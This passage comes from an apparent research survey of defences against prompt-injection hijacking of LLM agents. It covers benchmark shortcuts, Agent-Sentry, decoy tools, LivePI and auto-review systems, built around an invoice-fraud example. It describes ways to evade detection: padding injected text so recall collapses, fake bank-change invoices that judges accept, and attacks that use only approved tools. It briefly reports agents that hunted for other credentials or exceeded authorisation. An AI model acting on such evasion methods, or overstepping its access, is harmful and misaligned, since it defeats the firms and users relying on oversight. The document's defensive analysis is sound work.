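The word-frequency classifier has no model of tasks or users, so something else must explain its near-perfect scores within each benchmark. On AgentDrift, the word that most strongly indicated a harmless run was "2026". It appears in 74% of the ordinary clean training runs and 85% of the resisted injections, but in only 5% of the hijackings. The date helps identify which set of instructions Llama was following when it wrote the run, but it isn't evidence of whether an agent is serving an attacker.

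Pinjari and Saint-Germain had measured similar repetition in their own data. Almost 29% of the injected texts contain an address at the same invented domain, and three quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000. They trace this to the single worked example in each set of instructions and to Llama's tendency to reuse a pattern. They recommend hiding domains and amounts in tests, but this may not be enough. When Abbasi and colleagues removed names or digits, the word-frequency classifier's AUROC changed by at most 0.001, so the clues are evidently spread over many ordinary words.

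The detectors did not seem to rely much on recognising AgentDrift's fictional users instead of the attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues divided the data again so that no user appeared in both training and testing, they found no measurable drop in AUROC in 25 comparisons.

AgentDojo's clues are cruder, with five fixed pieces of attack text occurring in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the clean ones. A rule that looked for these pieces of text would have an AUROC of 0.998. The same text also occurs in 94.7% of the failed attacks, so the rule detects attempts to hijack the agent, whether or not they succeed. It would miss an attack that used new wording.

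Because of these shortcuts, a high score on either benchmark, including DriftNet's published F1 of 0.983, is weak evidence of how well a detector finds hijackings elsewhere. The shortcuts don't prove that any particular published detector relies on them.

### What the attacker can write

Attackers control some of the clues detectors use. On unfamiliar tools, most of the behaviour model's remaining signal came from the length of the tool results, which the attacker partly writes. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the length of the injected text in AgentDrift's hijacked runs, the combined model's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, the sequence network's from 68.2% to zero and the rebuilt DriftNet's from 79.6% to 53.1%.

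They didn't test whether the altered injections would still hijack an agent. On AgentDojo, the same change slightly raised the combined model's recall because the relationship between length and hijacking is reversed there. Length is therefore a poor sign of hijacking even when no attacker is manipulating it.

Only one of the eleven audited evaluations included attackers who adapt to the defence. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents Praetor, which learns from normal runs which tool may follow the last few calls and which arguments each tool usually receives, then blocks any call that doesn't fit. Dang considered an attacker who doesn't know these rules and one who has seen some of the normal runs and tries to reconstruct the rules.

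Praetor allowed the order of tools in 14 of 1,000 automatically generated data-theft sequences, and its checks on arguments stopped all 14. However, 14 attempts are too few to rule out a true success rate as high as 23%. The checks on text arguments, which accept anything close enough to past values, were weaker, and one kind of attack got past them 18% of the time. Dang concludes that sensitive arguments need an exact list of permitted values, which for the invoice would again be the firm's list of known accounts.

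### Limits of the study and recommendations for testing

Abbasi and colleagues tested one pair of benchmarks in one direction, with no adaptive attacker. AgentDrift is synthetic, and GPT-4o alone produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs. Most of their trained detectors are deliberately simple, and the rebuilt DriftNet may differ from the original. They also ran AlignmentCheck without LlamaFirewall's other protections. When they left out whole settings of AgentDojo instead of domains of AgentDrift, the combined model didn't consistently do worse than the behaviour model, so that reversal may be less common in real logs.

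Many of the analyses of trained detectors repeated earlier ones, so the researchers roughly knew what to expect. They fixed the plan for AlignmentCheck before running it. One of their predictions, that its precision at 2% prevalence would be clearly below 50% on both benchmarks, failed because the margin of error for Claude on AgentDojo extended up to 59%.

The base-rate calculation follows from the definitions, so it doesn't depend on any of this. The study first recommends that anyone who reports an AUROC also report precision at a fixed threshold for several stated prevalences, and say what kinds of clean runs the test included. Researchers should choose thresholds without using test data, state the tool coverage and include a test in which many tools are new. They should also run a simple word-frequency classifier alongside the proposed detector to show how much of the task can be solved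 from wording alone, and vary any feature of the text that an attacker could control, such as the length of a result.

Researchers who claim that a detector works or fails on a second benchmark should compare it with a version of the same detector trained on that benchmark. They should also run the same tests on judges that need no training, using the decision rule their users would get.

Abbasi and colleagues advise firms that already have a detector to check its threshold on their own sessions before relying on its alerts. Unlabelled sessions are enough to set the number of alerts per day, but someone has to read the flagged sessions to find out how many of the alerts are correct.

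## Combining action limits with detection

A firm can put a policy and a detector on the same assistant. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends using fixed rules outside the model wherever a rule can express what the firm wants, and detection for the remaining risk. The bookkeeper's firm can write "pay only accounts in the supplier records" as a fixed rule, but applying "pay only what Larkfield is really owed" takes judgement. The two controls also interact, because the policy determines which runs reach the detector.

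### How limits change the detector's task

If the firm cuts the assistant from eight tools to `read_email`, `look_up_supplier` and `make_payment`, and allows payments only to accounts on file, nearly every clean run will consist of the same few calls. A detector trained on normal runs then has less variety to learn, and legitimate sequences will rarely be missing from its training data, so it should raise fewer false alarms.

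The hijackings change as well:

| Event | Eight tools, any payee | Three tools, known payees |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the contracts | Succeeds, with an unusual sequence | Impossible without the email and file tools |
| Payment to 9026 | Succeeds, with the usual sequence | The policy blocks it and logs the refusal |
| Inflated payment to a supplier who is the attacker | Succeeds, with the usual sequence | Succeeds, with the usual sequence |

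The policy prevents the theft, which was the easiest of the three to recognise. It also blocks the payment to 9026, and the refused call is a useful warning, although a supplier that really had changed banks could cause the same refusal. The policy still allows the inflated payment because it uses only permitted tools and a permitted payee. A detector that looks for unusual runs would probably miss it too. Successful hijackings also become rarer, so a larger share of alerts will be false unless false alarms fall just as fast.

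This argument is based on how the two controls work. Testing it would require running one detector on the same agent under looser and tighter action limits, which no published study seems to have done.

### Agent-Sentry

Agent-Sentry, the defence built by Sequeira and colleagues, learns its action limits from earlier runs. For every argument of every call, it records where the value came from and whether the agent copied it, derived it or made it up. These records form a graph, which for the clean invoice run would include an arrow from the supplier lookup to the payment's account number.

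The agent reports these sources itself, in extra fields that Agent-Sentry adds to each tool and removes before the call runs. A hijacked agent could give a false source, so Agent-Sentry also searches the untrusted tool results for each value. It would find 9026 in the email even if the assistant attributed the number to the bookkeeper.

Agent-Sentry checks only calls that change something or send something out. Each of these goes first to a classifier that looks at the graph and not at the wording of any email or page. One version is a statistical model that uses 17 features, such as the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources, to estimate the probability *p* that the call is malicious:

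- *p* below 0.33: allow
- *p* from 0.33 up to 0.66: unclear
- *p* of 0.66 or more: block

The other version combines eleven handwritten tests, such as whether a particular tool has ever supplied the argument in a clean run. Both versions also learn from labelled attacks, so the bound isn't based on legitimate runs alone.

When a call is unclear, Agent-Sentry checks its sensitive argument values against a list of values from clean runs. It allows the call if those values are on the list and came from trusted sources. Otherwise, a language model judges the call using the user's request, the proposed call, the source of each argument, a few earlier calls and a short excerpt of the untrusted text around each value. The judge accepts a value from ordinary content, such as the amount on a bill, and rejects one from a passage that contains instructions for the agent.

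For the Larkfield payment, the decisions would probably be these:

| Account and source | Classifier | List of known values | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4471, from the supplier records | Allow | Not consulted | Not consulted |
| 9026, from an order in the email to pay it | Unclear | Not on the list | Block |
| 9026, from a false statement that Larkfield has changed banks | Unclear | Not on the list | Allow |

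Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in the last row. They say the judge won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks genuine and has the attacker's account number in the usual place.

Provenance, or where a value came from, can distinguish cases that a plain list of allowed values can't. In the test data, users sometimes ask the agent to email a particular person, and an attacker tries to make the agent email the same address. Progent has to allow the address in both cases or in neither. Agent-Sentry can distinguish them because it tracks whether the address came from the user's request or from a tool result.

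Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on 126 benign runs and 544 successful injections from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the benchmark whose tasks force agents to change their plans.

| Defence | Successful injections blocked | Benign runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry with handwritten tests, fitted and tested on the same runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Agent-Sentry with handwritten tests, on new runs | 93.2% | 87.1% |
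| Agent-Sentry with the statistical model, on new runs | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% |

The figures in the top row are the best known. Sequeira and colleagues consider the comparison in that row fair because the policies for Progent and CaMeL also draw on knowledge of the whole benchmark. But a firm would use the system on new runs, so the second row is a better guide. In that row, Agent-Sentry stopped about one benign run in eight.

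The statistical model did badly partly because it had few benign runs to learn from. It blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of benign runs on a larger collection of 5,380 runs, whose requests more often state the sensitive values. The results were weaker for shopping and GitHub tasks, where legitimate actions often use values from untrusted text. This fits the argument that hijackings are harder to detect when they resemble permitted work, but the comparison is between kinds of task, not policies.

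With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge alone did about as well on this collection, blocking 95.4% of attacks and allowing 98.0% of benign runs. The other checks therefore add little accuracy in this test, but they reduce the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 because only 3.1% of decisions reach the judge. They also make the defence depend less on one prompt. With an untuned prompt, the judge alone blocked 75.5% of attacks and allowed 82.0% of benign runs.

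All these tests replayed stored runs, and no attacker adapted to the defence. Agent-Sentry's scope excludes misleading answers, ambiguous requests, jailbreaks, and tampering with data on its way to the agent.

### Decoy tools and credentials

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) gives the agent three extra tools instead of removing any. These tools are decoys with names such as `export_all_user_data`, and they only return an error. *AgentShield* also plants five fake credentials, including a password and a key to an online service, and checks the arguments of every call for them. A separate check compares arguments such as account numbers and web addresses with a list of approved values.

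No legitimate task needs a decoy tool, so a call to one is strong evidence of hijacking, even where hijackings are rare. The decoys do nothing, so adding them doesn't increase the harm a hijacked agent can cause.

On AgentDojo, AgentShield flagged 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 clean runs with the same model, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.8%. Rassul and Rashid also report that AgentShield flagged all 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, but another of their tables shows no successful attacks on that model, so this result is doubtful.

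Most of the alarms came from the list of approved values. With GPT-4o-mini, the list raised 120 alarms and the decoy tools raised 15. The fake credentials raised none in the standard tests because the agents never opened the files that contained them. The low false-alarm rate therefore depends mainly on a complete list, and the bookkeeper's first payment to a new plumber who was not yet on the list would set off an alarm.

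In about 1,700 runs with attacks written to get around the defence, 84 attacks succeeded and AgentShield failed to flag seven of them. People wrote these attacks by hand, so an automated attacker might find more gaps.

Calls to decoys can also provide labelled hijackings for training a detector, without anyone reading logs. Rassul and Rashid trained a classifier on such labels, and it reached an F1 of 0.990 on two models absent from its training data. They tested it only on hijackings in which the agent called a decoy, so it may not detect those in which the agent doesn't.

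*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes five similar decoys, with names such as `admin_shell`, and puts their precision at 100% because no benign request leads to them. This figure is inferred from the design, not measured. Agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and started searching for other credentials, with no attacker involved. Such an agent could pick up a fake password and cause a false alarm.

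Attackers who use only approved tools and values don't set off any of the traps. In the invoice example, AgentShield would miss the inflated payment to a crooked supplier, as would the detector of unusual runs.

### A text screen and a policy before each call

*LivePI* tests a defence in which the detector's findings feed into the policy. The agent, OpenClaw, works with a user's own files and accounts. It ran on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Without the defence, 10.7% to 29.6% of the 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

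All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded against all five models. OpenClaw's software labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, so the models had no marker to distinguish a stranger's messages from the owner's. A more robust model can do little about such a mistake in the surrounding software.

The defence first screens text before the model reads it, looking for known patterns such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, text hidden in a web page, or claims to be an administrator. Like other filters of this kind, this screen would probably miss the false statement that Larkfield has changed banks.

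Before each tool call, a set of fixed rules decides whether to allow the call, send it to a person for review, or block it. The rules take into account the tool and its arguments, the estimated cost, the results of the text screen, and whether the agent has accessed secrets in the same session. The strictest rule that applies decides the outcome. For example, the agent may be free to open a web page at the start of a session but need approval after it has read a password file. Once the rules have blocked too many calls in a session, they block all further ones.

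Other checks run after a call. They mask passwords in the result and record warning signs that can make the policy stricter later in the session.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero. Of 899 calls on ordinary tasks, it sent eight to review and blocked one. However, the developers wrote seven of the rules for the kinds of resource that the attacks targeted, such as wallets and firewalls, and they tested the defence with only one model. The zero rate also depends on a person refusing every attack that the policy sent for review.

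### Stopping a call or reviewing the log

A check before a call can prevent harm, but it has to decide from what the agent has done so far. A later review can use the whole trajectory and anything that has come to light since, such as a reminder from Larkfield that nobody has paid the invoice. Which is better depends largely on whether the firm can undo the action. A reasonable division for the bookkeeper's assistant would be:

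| Action | Can the firm undo it? | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Add a calendar event | Yes | Afterwards, if at all |
| Pay an account on file | Often, by asking the supplier for a refund | Afterwards, with a cap on the daily total |
| Pay a new account | Only if the bank recalls the money in time | Before the call |
| Email a file to an outsider | No | Before the call |

Claude Code's auto mode divides actions in a similar way. Edits to files in the user's project skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control. The classifier mainly checks actions such as running commands, fetching web pages and using outside services.

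When auto mode blocks a call, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the session.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't use the network. To act outside the sandbox, Codex must make a request, which a separate model reviews. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer alternative,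 and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

With the sandbox, the reviewer has to assess only 7% of the actions but never sees the rest. If a reviewer checked the bookkeeper's assistant only when it paid new accounts, the inflated payment to a known supplier would go through without review.

In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it doesn't guarantee security. A test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs suggests a smaller benefit. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds. The two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, but a firm shouldn't assume that a reviewer will catch 99%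 of the attacks it faces.

Returning the agent to an earlier step is more disruptive than denying an action. If the injection entered at step 2 and the alarm comes at step 40, the agent has to repeat 38 steps without the injected text. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone the way a file can be restored. If the assistant has already paid Larkfield when the alarm comes, going back to step 2 could make it pay twice.

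A detector that raises many false alerts can still be useful if an alert triggers something less disruptive than a halt. The combined model that Abbasi and colleagues tested would raise 1,882 false alerts in 10,000 sessions, far too many to stop the assistant each time. The firm could instead let a flagged session continue and ask for confirmation only if the assistant tries to pay a new account or send a file to an outsider. If one clean session in 20 includes such an action, and false alerts are no more common in those sessions than in others, the bookkeeper would see about 94 unnecessary prompts instead of 1,882 halts. The real number would probably be higher, because things like changed bank details cause false alerts.

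The detector can also select which calls get a more careful check. In auto mode, a fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless calls, and the classifier then reasons about the flagged calls in more detail, which reduced the share of harmless calls it blocked to 0.4%. But the more careful check also clears some dangerous calls. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The sample is small and these cases were not hijackings, but the trade-off applies to any system that blocks a call only when two checks agree.

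### The arithmetic of layers

If either of two layers can stop an attack, the attack succeeds only when both miss it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of attacks that the two layers miss. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is *p*₁*p*₂. For example, if each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both.

The invoice example shows why this can be far too optimistic. Suppose attackers hijack the assistant 200 times, with 180 attempts to steal files and 20 inflated payments to a crooked supplier. The policy blocks every theft but none of the payments. The detector is good at recognising thefts and poor at recognising the payments. These numbers are invented:

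| | File thefts | Inflated payments | All hijackings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Missed by the policy | 0 | 20 | 20 (10%) |
| Missed by the detector | 9 | 16 | 25 (12.5%) |
| Missed by both | 0 | 16 | 16 (8%) |

Of the 200 attacks, 16 succeed, because the attacks that get past the policy are mostly ones the detector can't recognise either. Multiplying 10% by 12.5% would wrongly give 1.25%, or between two and three successful attacks. If the attackers notice and switch entirely to inflated payments, 160 out of 200 get past both layers.

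A correction for correlated errors is

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where φ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if they are independent and about 0.68 in the example.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how strongly the errors of real layers coincide. Yang compared a set of 174 fixed rules with four language model judges on 560 actions that a safe system should block, such as leaking credentials.

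| Pair | Missed separately | Predicted, if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Multiplying the separate failure rates worked for estimating how often the rules and the judge failed together, but it underestimated how often the two judges failed together by a factor of almost five. The two judges' failures had a correlation of about 0.43. The judges may read the text in a similar way, or some actions may be hard for any judge to assess. Yang's data could not distinguish between these explanations.

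A layer's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Yang extended the rules to cover more cloud services, which reduced their miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed.

The benefit of adding rules or another judge also depended on what happens when a layer refers an action to a person. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted how many of the actions the group missed were caught by an extra layer. If a referral counts as a miss, the rules caught 86 across the four groups and a fourth judge caught 22. If a referral counts as a catch, the rules caught 31 and a fourth judge caught 21. A firm whose staff approve most requests without reading them is closer to the first case.

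The study did not test the layers against an attacker who adapted to them, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in one collection that fell outside the area they were written for.

When any layer can block a call, false alarms add up across layers, as they do across the steps of a run. If two layers each wrongly stop 5% of legitimate calls and their errors are independent, together they stop 9.75%. A second judge that makes mostly the same mistakes as the first adds fewer false alarms than an independent one would, but it also catches few additional attacks.

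Layers of defense protect a firm better when they rely on different information. Auto mode's classifier doesn't see tool results, so text that gets past the injection probe can't reach the classifier directly. In the invoice example, a text screen, a judge and the bookkeeper could all accept the account ending 9026 if the email were their only source for the number. A comparison with the supplier records could still reveal the wrong account.
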